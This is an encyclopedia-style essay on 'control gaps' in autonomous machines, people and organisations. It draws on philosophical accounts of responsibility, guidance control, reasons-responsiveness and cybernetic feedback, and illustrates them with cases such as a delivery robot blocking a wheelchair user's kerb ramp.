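# Control Gaps in Autonomous Systems

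## What is a control gap?

A control gap is a shortfall in an agent's control over its own conduct. The agent reliably brings about effects, but its actions do not respond to the considerations that should govern them. The philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp introduced the term in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), applying it to machines that decide and act without human oversight, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The term also applies to people and organisations.

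In a small invented example, a delivery robot carries groceries along city pavements with nobody steering it. It holds its course well and stops within a few centimetres of where its software plans to stop. It halts at a dropped kerb, where the pavement is lowered to let wheels on and off the road, and waits for the traffic. A woman in a wheelchair crosses towards it and has to stop because the robot is blocking her way. Its software has categories for walking pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles and treats everything else as a fixed obstacle, so it classes her with bollards and litter bins. The rule for a fixed obstacle is to keep a distance and wait for a clear route, so the robot stays where it is, and the woman is still in the road when the lights change.

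The robot has plenty of causal control, meaning the power to bring about effects through its own operation, whether or not the reasons support those effects. It sets its own speed, heading and position, and its position determines whether the ramp is free. It has clear reasons to move, since she needs the ramp, the road is about to become dangerous for her, and the robot could reverse a metre with a delay of only a few seconds. These facts make no difference to its behaviour, as it would stand on the same spot for just as long if a real bollard were in her place.

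A similar case occurred in Pittsburgh in October 2019. The Pitt News, in *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), reported that Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, could not leave Forbes Avenue because a Starship Technologies robot was waiting on the kerb ramp. Ackerman writes on the site of the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ) that she sat in the street as the light turned green before she could squeeze onto the pavement. The University of Pittsburgh paused its tests of the robots. It resumed them after Starship changed the software, according to Axios in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. This suggests that the problem was how the robots behaved at ramps, not a broken part.

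### The definition and its parts

The same two philosophers gave the fullest statement of the idea a year later, in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024). On their definition, there is a control gap if and only if the causal control that an agent actually has falls short of the level of moral control that it should have or emulate. By "moral control" they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who worked out this kind of control in a 1998 book on responsibility, called it "guidance control", meaning control through a process that is the agent's own and that recognises reasons, including moral ones, and can act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks prefer "moral control" because they want to stay neutral on exactly how to understand the control that responsibility requires. This report uses the older term, "guidance control".

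"Actually has" means that we judge the agent as it is, in the conditions it meets. Suppose an improved robot could tell a wheelchair from a bollard in a dry test yard but not in heavy rain. On a wet street, it would have the lesser control, regardless of its test results.

The phrase "falls short of" is odd because it compares two different kinds of control. Better brakes and finer steering would give the delivery robot more causal control, but they would not help the woman, because the robot's movements would still not be connected to her need. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that moral control comes in levels and degrees, and that an agent has a control gap exactly if it exposes others to morally unacceptable risks. An agent can therefore have imperfect moral control without having a control gap.

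The words "should have" make the standard a moral one. Engineers can establish from the robot's logs what it responded to, but not what it should have responded to. What it should respond to also depends on where it works. In a locked warehouse with no people, the same robot running the same software would have far fewer reasons to respond to, and it might have no control gap.

The definition ends with "or emulate" because many agents cannot have guidance control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish minimal agents from moral agents. A minimal agent has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions, and can reason, decide and act on its own. A moral agent can also recognise moral considerations (receptivity) and apply them in its choices and actions (reactivity), which is why it can be a fit target for blame. Autonomous machines usually count as minimal agents. If the definition covered only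 the control that an agent should *have*, it would require such machines to have something they cannot. To emulate guidance control, a machine has to behave as a reasons-responsive agent would, whether or not it is one. The delivery robot would do this if it cleared the ramp for anyone who needed it, in rain as well as sunshine, even if it had no grasp of danger or decency.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that semi-autonomous machines, which act independently in some situations but cannot set their own goals, are not even minimal agents. They add that fully autonomous machines able to work well across a wide range of areas are rare, if any exist. A robot whose dispatchers choose every destination may well be semi-autonomous, in which case a definition about agents would seem not to apply to it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks address this by treating the machine and its operators as one system, which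 they say can and should emulate moral control.

Operators, as the term is used here, are people who contribute directly to what a system does while it runs. Enablers, such as designers, software engineers, manufacturers and regulators, make the system possible without operating it. The delivery robot has no operator during its trip, though someone at a remote desk who could take over the steering would be one. The engineers who chose the list of object categories are enablers, and so is the city department that licensed the robots for the pavement. The distinction matters because a minimal agent cannot answer for its own shortcomings. Any duty to correct them has to fall on the people involved with the robot, who in this example are mostly enablers and were not at the kerb.

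Human beings can have control gaps too. The standard case in the philosophical literature is the drunk driver. He can still steer and accelerate, and the car responds, but alcohol has dulled his ability to recognise reasons for slowing down and to act on them in time. He therefore has less guidance control than a driver should have. Organisations differ from most machines in that philosophers often regard them as moral agents, and they have operators as well as enablers, since their members carry out their actions. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of an organisation that has grown quickly while its management structure has become outdated. Information that one member passes on may never reach the people who need it. In the invented case, a delivery company might double its fleet in a year and keep sending complaints about blocked ramps to an inbox that nobody reads. The company would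 then have its own control gap in addition to the robot's, and reprogramming the robot would not remove it.

A control gap can exist for a long time before the agent has an accident or violates an obligation. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call such a gap latent. If the robot worked for six months on a route where no wheelchair user happened to need a ramp while it was waiting there, it would have a spotless record but still have the gap. The drunk driver who gets home safely is in a similar position. Good results can also conceal the defect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, and a test on similar photographs would never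 have revealed this.

### From responsibility to control

The literature that led to the idea began with a question about blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the ordinary way of assigning responsibility, which requires control. An operating manual passes control from manufacturer to operator because it specifies how the device will behave, so the operator can handle it predictably. A machine that changes its own rules while it works breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly implemented. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough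 control to take responsibility for a growing class of machine actions, and that society would have to face this gap because it would not give up such machines.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war and reached a more drastic conclusion, that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical. A just war, he argued, requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with no targeting error or confusion in its orders. Sparrow considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found that none of them could justly be blamed.

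The aircraft in this example has excellent causal control, since it hits the target it selected, but it fails to respond properly to a surrender. Sparrow compared machines of this kind with child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not fully control them but not mature enough to be held responsible for what they do. Much the same is true of minimal agents.

Campaigners and diplomats had meanwhile begun calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons, without a detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed one based on guidance control. They argued that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person who merely presses a button when a light comes on has causal influence but may lack the information or options to govern the outcome. They proposed two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond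 to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to be in a position to understand both the system's capabilities and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. They compared a system that fails the tracking condition to a person acting under potent drugs or a phobia, whose mind causes their behaviour but does not exercise the right kind of rational control over it.

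Hindriks and Veluwenkamp coined the term "control gap". Their 2024 article credits their earlier one with defining it and with arguing that gaps in artificial agents result from faulty risk management. Matthias and Sparrow had been concerned that nobody could fairly take the blame, but Hindriks and Veluwenkamp locate the problem in the deficient control itself, which is dangerous whether or not anyone disputes who is to blame. They also deny that responsibility gaps exist, a claim that other philosophers contest. The terminology is still changing. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones: "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern the difficulty of identifying who is to blame, and "control misalignments", which concern how control is distributed.

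### Malfunctions and runaway machines

A malfunction is a departure from how a machine is supposed to work, which is usually defined by its specification. Matthias describes the traditional rule: the operator answers for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for one with a flaw in its construction. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A control gap is measured against the reasons the agent should respond to, and a specification can leave some of those out. The delivery robot does what its designers specified, so its control gap is not a malfunction. If its axle snapped and it came to rest against a wall, out of everyone's way, that would be a malfunction but would not in itself show a control gap. A technician can repair a malfunction by restoring the machine to its specification,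 but this would not close the delivery robot's control gap, because the robot would go back to the ramp.

The two can still occur together, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that an agent may malfunction because of a control gap. The distinction is even less clear for learning machines. A system that learns by trial and error in its working environment has to make errors to improve, so Matthias regards those errors as a feature of the design and not merely a product flaw. One of his examples is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. In a sense, the lift is working as intended. When a specification permits errors in advance, meeting it is little evidence that the machine's conduct is acceptable, so we need some other standard to judge that conduct.

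A control gap also differs from people's loss of control over a machine, which Matthias traces through the history of programming. The programmer of a conventional program determines every line and can correct any of them. The designer of a neural network cannot directly read what the network has learned, and if a machine keeps learning in use, its surroundings gain some of the designer's influence over it. This loss of control concerns whether people can predict the machine, inspect it and step in, whereas a control gap concerns how well the agent's own conduct fits the reasons that bear on it.

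A control gap and a lack of direct human control can each occur without the other. The delivery company may be able to read every rule in its robot's software and halt the whole fleet with one command, but the gap remains because the rules don't cover the woman on the crossing. Matthias points out that nobody could direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building in real time. If the worst the lifts do is keep people waiting a little, this lack of direct human control is not a control gap.

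Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it anyway in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. On their account, the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and its effects trace back to someone who understands them. On the 2024 definition, the weapon would still have a control gap, because the commander's willingness to break the law does not lower the level of control that the weapon should emulate.

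## What separates guiding an outcome from merely causing it?

An agent can cause an outcome without controlling it. The philosopher Donald Davidson illustrated the difference in *Freedom to Act* (1973) with a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The want and the belief unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens. His wish has caused what he wished for, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

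The case was a problem for Davidson's theory, on which an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs and desires both make sense of it and cause it. The climber's loosened grip seems to meet both conditions. Davidson contrasted it with an example from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The odd link in that causal chain is outside the killer, and Davidson was unsure whether a better theory could exclude it. The climber's odd link is internal, between the wish and the loosening of the grip, and Davidson despaired of spelling out the right causal route from one to the other.

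Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Intentional action is not supposed to be accidental, and philosophers commonly explain this in terms of control, as Carter and Shepherd (2023) note in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*. Di Nucci applies this explanation to both examples in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, saying that the gunman cannot control the pigs and that the climber is not in control of the rope when he lets go of it.

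Di Nucci argues that adding detail to the intention cannot exclude the accidents, because we can always construct a new one that fits the plan. If the gunman intends to kill with a bullet to the chest, the bullet might hit a protective vest and knock the victim onto a knife. Even a perfect match between plan and event would not be enough for control. Di Nucci imagines Ian, whose bullet kills Jen exactly as he planned, but only because an invisible superhero caught it halfway and steered it to the target. Although Ian's intention caused the shot, the superhero controlled the bullet.

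### Readiness to correct

Harry Frankfurt looked for the difference in what happens during a movement rather than in what came before it. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), quoted by Di Nucci, he calls behaviour purposive when some mechanism is in place to adjust its course and compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere. A person's pupils adjust in this way when the light fades, but the person does not guide them. A movement is under a person's guidance, and so counts as an action, only when the person is the one ready to adjust it. Frankfurt thought other animals could guide their movements too. In his example, cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs.

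Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. The car is still under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so "more or less effectively". A sleeping driver does not meet the first condition, and a driver whose brakes and steering have failed does not meet the second, though all three cars might follow the same path downhill. To tell them apart, we have to ask what would happen if a child ran into the road. The climber similarly lacked control, because if he had thought better of his wish as his hands began to slip, they would presumably have gone on slipping.

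More than one party can guide the same outcome. Di Nucci considers a version of the shooting in which the superhero watches the bullet but doesn't need to touch it, because Ian's aim is good. Perhaps both then have guidance and kill Jen intentionally, since the superhero could easily have saved her. A person who supervises a machine might share guidance with it in the same way, but only if that person could intervene in time.

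Frankfurt's "guidance" requires less than Fischer and Ravizza's "guidance control", which they tied to recognising moral reasons. In Frankfurt's sense, a spider guides its legs even though it recognises no moral reasons.

### Control as a success rate

Frankfurt's phrase "more or less effectively" allows for degrees of control but gives no way to measure them. Shepherd (2013) proposes one in *The contours of control*, beginning with Frankie, a baseball player who has never hit a home run and who, in practice, hits the tee more often than the ball. After seeing a film about self-belief, Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. His intention caused an outcome that matched it perfectly. But he lacks the ability to do it again, especially under slightly different conditions. If the ball had come in an inch higher or one mile per hour faster, he would probably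 have missed.

Shepherd turns this thought into a definition. Take an agent, an intention and a level of success, such as landing a dart within an inch of the bullseye. Then take a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances in which the agent has that intention and tries to carry it out. The agent's degree of control, for that intention and that level of success, is a proportion:

degree of control = circumstances in which the agent reaches the level ÷ all circumstances in the set

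In Shepherd's example, Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. The dart hits the bullseye in 11, lands within one inch in 46, and lands within five inches in 82. His control is therefore 0.11, 0.46, or 0.82, depending on how close the dart has to land.

The result also depends on which circumstances go into the set. Shepherd distinguishes "narrow" control, measured with the agent's surroundings held constant, from "wide" control, measured while they vary. An amateur who throws well in his own pub with his own darts, but badly elsewhere, has less wide control than his usual scores suggest. "Hot" control covers circumstances in which something like fear or temptation interferes with the intention, and "cold" control covers those without such interference. Shepherd's basketball player Nic normally makes 91 per cent of his free throws, but misses the one his team needs to avoid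 defeat, when the crowd is screaming and his nerves fail.

Shepherd's later book, *The Shape of Agency* (2021), argues against combining such figures into one. An agent might score 0.8 in one set of circumstances, 0.7 in another and 0.26 in a third, and an average would hide the reasons for the difference. Shepherd compares an agent's control to a histogram with many dimensions, so there may be no clean answer to which of two agents has more control. We also learn little from a high score until we know which circumstances it covers. Shepherd wants the set of circumstances to be informative about the agent, but he lets its contents depend partly on the interests of whoever selects it, so a manufacturer and a pedestrian could reasonably choose different sets for the same vehicle.

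Shepherd uses this measure to answer Davidson. A result comes about in the right way if it is within the agent's normal range in similar circumstances, and if the causal pathway behind it normally produces the agent's successes. The climber's case fails this test only because panic is not a dependable way of letting go of a rope. If a climber's hands slackened every time he had such a wish, his success rate would be high, but he would still not be guiding his hands in Frankfurt's sense, because he could not stop them. Shepherd holds the intention fixed across the set, so it is hard to see how his measure could reflect what would happen if the climber changed his mind. Frankfurt's readiness to correct therefore seems to be a separate requirement, which a success rate does not fully capture.

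On Shepherd's account, a single outcome is weak evidence of how much control an agent has. Suppose Dwight, who makes half of his free throws, throws twice in the same way, and one ball goes in while the other bounces off the rim because of random variation. Shepherd holds that Dwight exercised the same degree of control both times. A low degree of control also does not excuse an agent. Someone who fires blindly into a dark room, hoping to hit a person inside, has little control over whether the shot kills, but if the person dies, the shooter has committed murder.

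### Feedback loops and requisite variety

Engineers often study control in things that have no intentions. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, mentions the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam, and when it slows down, they drop and let more steam in. The governor reacts to the speed itself, so it does not need to predict the load on the engine. Wheeler borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's general point that controlling something does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A skilled footballer taking a free kick cannot control the wind but can allow for it.

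*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Its next reading includes the effect of that action. Doing nothing is one of the available decisions, so Frankfurt's coasting driver is running such a loop but has not yet needed to intervene. To choose well, the decision-maker also needs a good model of its surroundings, a requirement the paper takes from a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Without such a model, it could not work out what its interventions would do.

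A loop can work properly and still have too few responses. Under the law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it may meet. The law was formulated in 1956 by Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Suppose a controller faces twelve possible disturbances and has three possible responses, and any given response leads to a different result for each disturbance. If only one result is acceptable, each response can produce it for at most one disturbance, so the controller can cope with at most three of the twelve.

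Ashby's law helps explain the success rates that Shepherd measures. Frankie responds to every pitch with the same blind swing, so he succeeds only when the pitch happens to suit it. A professional batter can adjust the swing to the pitch.

Variety depends partly on strength and timing. Chin and colleagues point out that a heating system lacks variety if it cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard, or if it measures the temperature only once a year. They distinguish the "intrinsic" variety of what a system can do from the "effective" variety of what it will do. A powerful heater whose settings never let it run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety, and only effective variety counts towards control. The delivery robot that could have reversed off the ramp, but had no rule for doing so, lacked effective variety.

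### Setting goals as well as reaching them

A thermostat may have a sound feedback loop and all the variety it needs, but someone else chose the temperature. Chin and colleagues therefore define control more broadly, as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. Nor does a lottery winner control the draw, because nobody can win it reliably without cheating.

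The paper uses "entity" for whatever sets the goals and "system" for whatever the entity uses to achieve them. With a thermostat, the entity is the person who chose the temperature. The two can overlap, as when a teacher sets a goal for a class and is also part of the system used to reach it. An AI can count as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

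On this account, control has four aspects:

- The entity can set goals, and can change or abandon them when they fail or no longer serve their purpose.
- The system has a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention.
- The system has enough effective variety to deal with the disturbances it meets.
- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole and, where the parts affect one another, with each other.

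Chin and colleagues illustrate alignment with a haulage company and its truck drivers. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after work is irrelevant to the company, but a wish to get home early by skipping the last few deliveries is misaligned with the company's goals. The company cannot replace the drivers' goals with its own, so it uses rules and bonuses to influence what they do.

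Such rules can reduce variety. Drivers with wide discretion can detour around a closed road, but they can also use that discretion for purposes the company does not share. A rule that prevents the misuse may also prevent the useful detour, so the company can lose control over the result by controlling its drivers more tightly.

The framework also distinguishes between levels of control. The company can control its deliveries without deciding how a driver takes each bend. People can also lose control even if no machine gains it. One of Chin and colleagues' examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The court faces more disturbances than before and may no longer have the capacity to handle them.

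### Skilful pursuit of a bad goal

A competent assassin could satisfy all these accounts. She adjusts her aim as the target moves and hits it nineteen times out of twenty in any weather. She has a response ready for every obstacle, sets her own goals, and chooses accomplices who want what she wants. Sparrow's autonomous aircraft could satisfy the accounts nearly as well when it bombs soldiers who have surrendered.

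On these accounts, the killing does not count against either of them, because the goal is taken as given. Frankfurt's adjustments keep behaviour on course, whatever the course is. Shepherd compares the result with the agent's own intention. Ashby's controller keeps certain variables within a desired range, but his law does not determine which range anyone should desire. Chin and colleagues do require alignment, but they judge it against the entity's own higher-level goals, so a criminal gang with loyal members counts as well aligned.

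Theories of control can therefore describe only one side of a control gap, the control that an agent actually has, though this is not a defect in the theories themselves.

Shepherd's account offers the most precise way to state a control gap, once we add a moral standard to compare the machine's control against. It measures control relative to an intention or a goal, and Shepherd uses goals to compare dart players whose detailed plans differ. We could choose a goal that moral reasons support, such as keeping a crossing clear for anyone who needs it, and test the machine in circumstances like those it will meet. A control gap would then be a success rate too low for the risks involved. This approach suits machines that can only emulate guidance control, since it measures only behaviour.

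For Shepherd, an agent has control over a goal only if the goal plays a part in causing its behaviour. But a machine may have a control gap because nobody gave it the relevant goal, so we would have to change the measure to count how often the machine does what the goal requires, whether or not it is pursuing that goal. We would also have to keep the figures for different groups apart, as Shepherd's objection to averaging suggests. A machine that gives way to 99 people in every 100 might have an excellent overall score and still never give way to wheelchair users.

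The other accounts could help explain a gap once we had found it. Ashby's law can help us look for missing responses, and Chin and colleagues' four aspects can help us trace the failure to a sensor, a decision rule or a conflict between the machine's goals and those of the organisation using it. But a machine could have a high success rate because of accidental features of its surroundings, as the classifier that relied on snow did, without being sensitive to the facts that matter. To rule this out, we need to know which reasons the behaviour should respond to, and how it would change if those reasons changed.

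## What does guidance control require?

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an agent can have guidance control over an action even if the agent could not have done anything else. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) explains this with two driving examples.

On one trip, a driver wants to turn right, so he signals, turns the wheel and guides the car round the corner. The car is working normally, and he could have turned left. On another trip, he does exactly the same things in a car with a hidden fault. If he tried to steer anywhere else, the car would veer right along the path it actually takes. He never tries, so the fault doesn't affect the journey.

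Fischer holds that the driver has guidance control on both drives, because he steers the car to the right rather than merely causing it to go there, as he might by sneezing or having a seizure. When the steering works, he also has "regulative control", the power to guide the car differently. Frankfurt's coasting driver guided his car partly because he could correct its course. The driver with faulty steering cannot do this, so on Fischer's view his control must lie in how the turn actually comes about.

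### Responsibility without alternatives

In *Precis of Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) claim that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. Fischer supports this with an example from John Locke. A man stays in a room for his own reasons, unaware that he is locked in. Locke says the man stays voluntarily.

A critic could reply that the man still had alternatives, since he could have decided to leave or tried the door. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt removed such alternatives by imagining an intervener who wants an agent to make a particular choice, watches the agent's brain, and will interfere if the agent shows any inclination to choose otherwise. The agent makes the desired choice, so the intervener does nothing. The agent seems as responsible as anyone else who makes that choice, but could not have chosen otherwise.

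The agent might still have blushed, for example, which would have alerted the intervener. Fischer calls such possibilities mere "flickers of freedom". In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) asks us to imagine an agent who has no alternatives at all and to suppose that this is why he is not responsible. Fischer finds it hard to believe that adding the possibility of an involuntary blush would make him responsible. William Rowe and R. Jay Wallace objected that Fischer had simply stipulated which alternatives matter. Fischer concedes that he has no decisive argument, but doubts that anyone could have one on such a disputed question.

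Fischer also has a reason for wanting the conclusion. If causal determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, which may mean that nobody can ever do otherwise. He does not think our status as responsible agents should depend on whether physicists find that the basic laws carry probabilities of 100 or 99 per cent. He admits that this makes the theory attractive but does not show that it is true.

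Omissions are harder to judge. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, John sees a child struggling in the sea and walks on because he does not want to make the effort. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza hold that John is not responsible for not saving the child, but that he would be if the sharks were penned and a man would release them only if John jumped in. The free sharks are part of John's actual circumstances, whereas the man, like Frankfurt's intervener, would act only if John chose differently. Carl Ginet, who thinks responsibility does require the ability to do otherwise, sees no difference in John's control, since John could not have saved the child in either case. Fischer defends the distinction mainly by its fit with his judgements about the intervener cases, which will not persuade someone who also rejects those judgements.

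### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Fischer and Ravizza gave the full theory in their 1998 book, *Responsibility and Control*. Its central definition, as stated in Todd and Tognazzini's *A Problem for Guidance Control* (2008), is that an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from "the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way the action comes about, such as through ordinary practical reasoning.

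The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement explains why the standard is moderate. If a mechanism had to respond to every good reason, people who knowingly did wrong would lack control just because they did wrong. If it had to respond to only one, someone with an insane pattern of responses could count as having control. Fischer and Ravizza avoid both results by setting a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them.

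Todd and Tognazzini illustrate recognition, or receptivity, with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. The mechanism behind your decision is receptive to some degree if you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. But suppose you would not have recognised $6 million as a sufficient reason. Unless you had some explanation, we could hardly say you understood what was wrong with paying $5 million.

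Fischer and Ravizza therefore require "regular" receptivity, which has two parts:

- There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason.
- Those scenarios form an understandable pattern.

*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) reports that the pattern has to make sense to a third party who knows the agent's values and beliefs. Michael McKenna adds that Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer, so a bizarre pattern does not pass merely because the agent finds it natural. A longer list of reasons would not be enough to make the pattern sensible. In McKenna's example, Edwina would refrain from helping Edward only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. The pattern can have some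 gaps because everyone makes mistakes, and Fischer and Ravizza leave the acceptable number to judgement.

Reactivity, or acting on reasons, need only be "weak". This means there must be at least one possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it. If you would have turned down the $5 million ticket because of its price, your mechanism is reactive enough, even if you would have bought the ticket at every other ruinous price while knowing you should not.

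The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Matilda, who is thoroughly enjoying a dance. She would stop waltzing for $1,000 or more, but not if she heard that her mother had been badly hurt and needed her, though she would admit that she ought to. Her mechanism is still moderately responsive, because she recognises the reason she ignores and acts on enough others. It would not be moderately responsive if she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001.

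An agent must be able to recognise some moral reasons, but the reason it acts on in the test need not be moral. A person who sees moral reasons clearly but only ever acts on financial ones can therefore satisfy both conditions. Someone who responds expertly to prices but is unable to recognise any moral reason cannot.

### Why the test holds the mechanism fixed

Frankfurt's intervener creates a problem for a theory based on responding to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the musician Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. If Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar instead, Frank would normally be glad to switch. But a demon, Jerry Garcia, wants to hear the banjo and will manipulate Frank if he shows any sign of stopping. Frank would keep playing the banjo whatever anyone said to him, so he seems unresponsive to reasons even though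 Jerry has not interfered.

Fischer's solution is to test the process that actually produced the playing. We keep Frank's deliberation the same, remove Jerry and vary the reasons. Frank would then put down the banjo for Hendrix, which shows that his deliberation responds to reasons. If Jerry had stepped in, his manipulation would have produced the music instead, so we can learn nothing about Frank's deliberation from that scenario.

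The imagined scenarios are evidence about the process, and Frank does not need to be able to bring any of them about. Solubility is similar, a comparison Fischer also makes. A sugar lump in a sealed jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if no water can get in.

Holding the mechanism fixed also prevents us from crediting agents with abilities that were not at work. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, who has promised to collect a friend from the airport but is depressed, has trouble getting off the couch and never arrives. They assess her control by how her depressed reasoning would respond to other reasons, not by how she would reason if she were well. A drunk driver's control likewise depends on how he responds while drunk, though he may still be responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Fischer and Ravizza (*Replies*, 2000) point out that two people can be equally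 out of control through drink but differ in responsibility because of how they became drunk.

### Making a mechanism one's own

A mechanism can respond well to reasons even if someone else installed it. Fischer and Ravizza imagine Mary, a firm supporter of abortion rights until a surgeon secretly implants the opposite preferences in her. Her new outlook responds to reasons, since she would change her mind if she recognised good reasons to support abortion. But they judge that she is not responsible for acting on it, at least at first, because the choices are not yet hers.

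On their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This consists in acquiring certain beliefs, typically over the course of a moral upbringing. Fischer's 2006 article gives three conditions:

- The person sees that their choices and actions have effects in the world.
- The person accepts that, because of how they use this power, they are a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude.
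- The person bases this view of themselves on the evidence in an appropriate way.

Mary could meet these conditions later, perhaps by finding out about the surgery and accepting the preferences it gave her.

Alfred Mele objected with the case of Phil, who has become convinced that moral responsibility is a useful myth. Phil still cares about other people's well-being and acts accordingly, but he does not believe that he is a fair target for resentment, so on this account he is not responsible for anything he does. Andrew Eshleman made the related point that a person's refusal to see themselves as the source of a harm is often part of what they are guilty of. Fischer replied that he was willing to drop the condition about being a fair target and keep the other two.

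That change would not help with a manipulator who implants the right beliefs along with everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fischer grants that the victims in some such cases, devised by Derk Pereboom, are responsible for what they do but not blameworthy. Frankfurt goes further and holds that a person who receives a whole new character from a manipulator is responsible for the conduct it leads to. Ishtiyaque Haji agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that a person's history matters to responsibility, but he puts it in a separate requirement, that the person's values be authentic, rather than in his account of control. Ownership is therefore the part of guidance control that is least clearly a matter of control.

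### A blind spot for one person

Todd and Tognazzini devised a case in which the whole definition seems to be satisfied but to give the wrong answer. Tony slaps you in the face to amuse a friend. Your pain is a reason not to slap you, but there is no possible scenario in which Tony's mechanism operates and he recognises that reason. He can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason. For example, he recognises that he should not slap Jessica because it would hurt her, and in at least one scenario he holds back for that reason.

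Tony's mechanism is his own, and through it he can recognise a wide range of reasons, including moral ones, and act on at least one of them. By Fischer and Ravizza's definition, he has guidance control when he slaps you. Todd and Tognazzini think it would be unfair to blame him, because he could not have recognised the reason against what he did. They made his motive amusement because some people would say that malice was enough to make him responsible.

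Fischer and Ravizza might answer that Tony's pattern of recognition is too strange to count as understandable, so he is not responsible for slapping you. But the same mechanism operates when he slaps Jessica, so the theory would also wrongly excuse him for that, even though he knows that her pain matters. If his pattern is understandable, the theory wrongly holds him responsible for slapping you.

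Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. The simplest is to say that anyone who can recognise some reasons can recognise them all, which would mean that someone like Tony could not exist. They find this hard to believe, since people seem to have local blind spots.

A more modest proposal is that a person who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This has some appeal, because if a friend admitted that he should not have broken a promise to Jim but claimed not to see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect he was being obstinate. But the problem remains if Tony cannot recognise anyone's pain as a reason and recognises every other type of reason. His mechanism is still receptive overall, even though he cannot recognise the reason not to act when pain is the only one.

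They prefer to add a requirement that the mechanism be receptive to the actual reason, meaning that there is a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. Under this requirement, Tony has guidance control when he slaps Jessica but not when he slaps you.

The added requirement is still easy to meet, because one scenario is enough. Tony would meet it if he would notice your pain in one encounter out of a thousand. Meeting it might make it fair to blame him, but it would do little to protect you.

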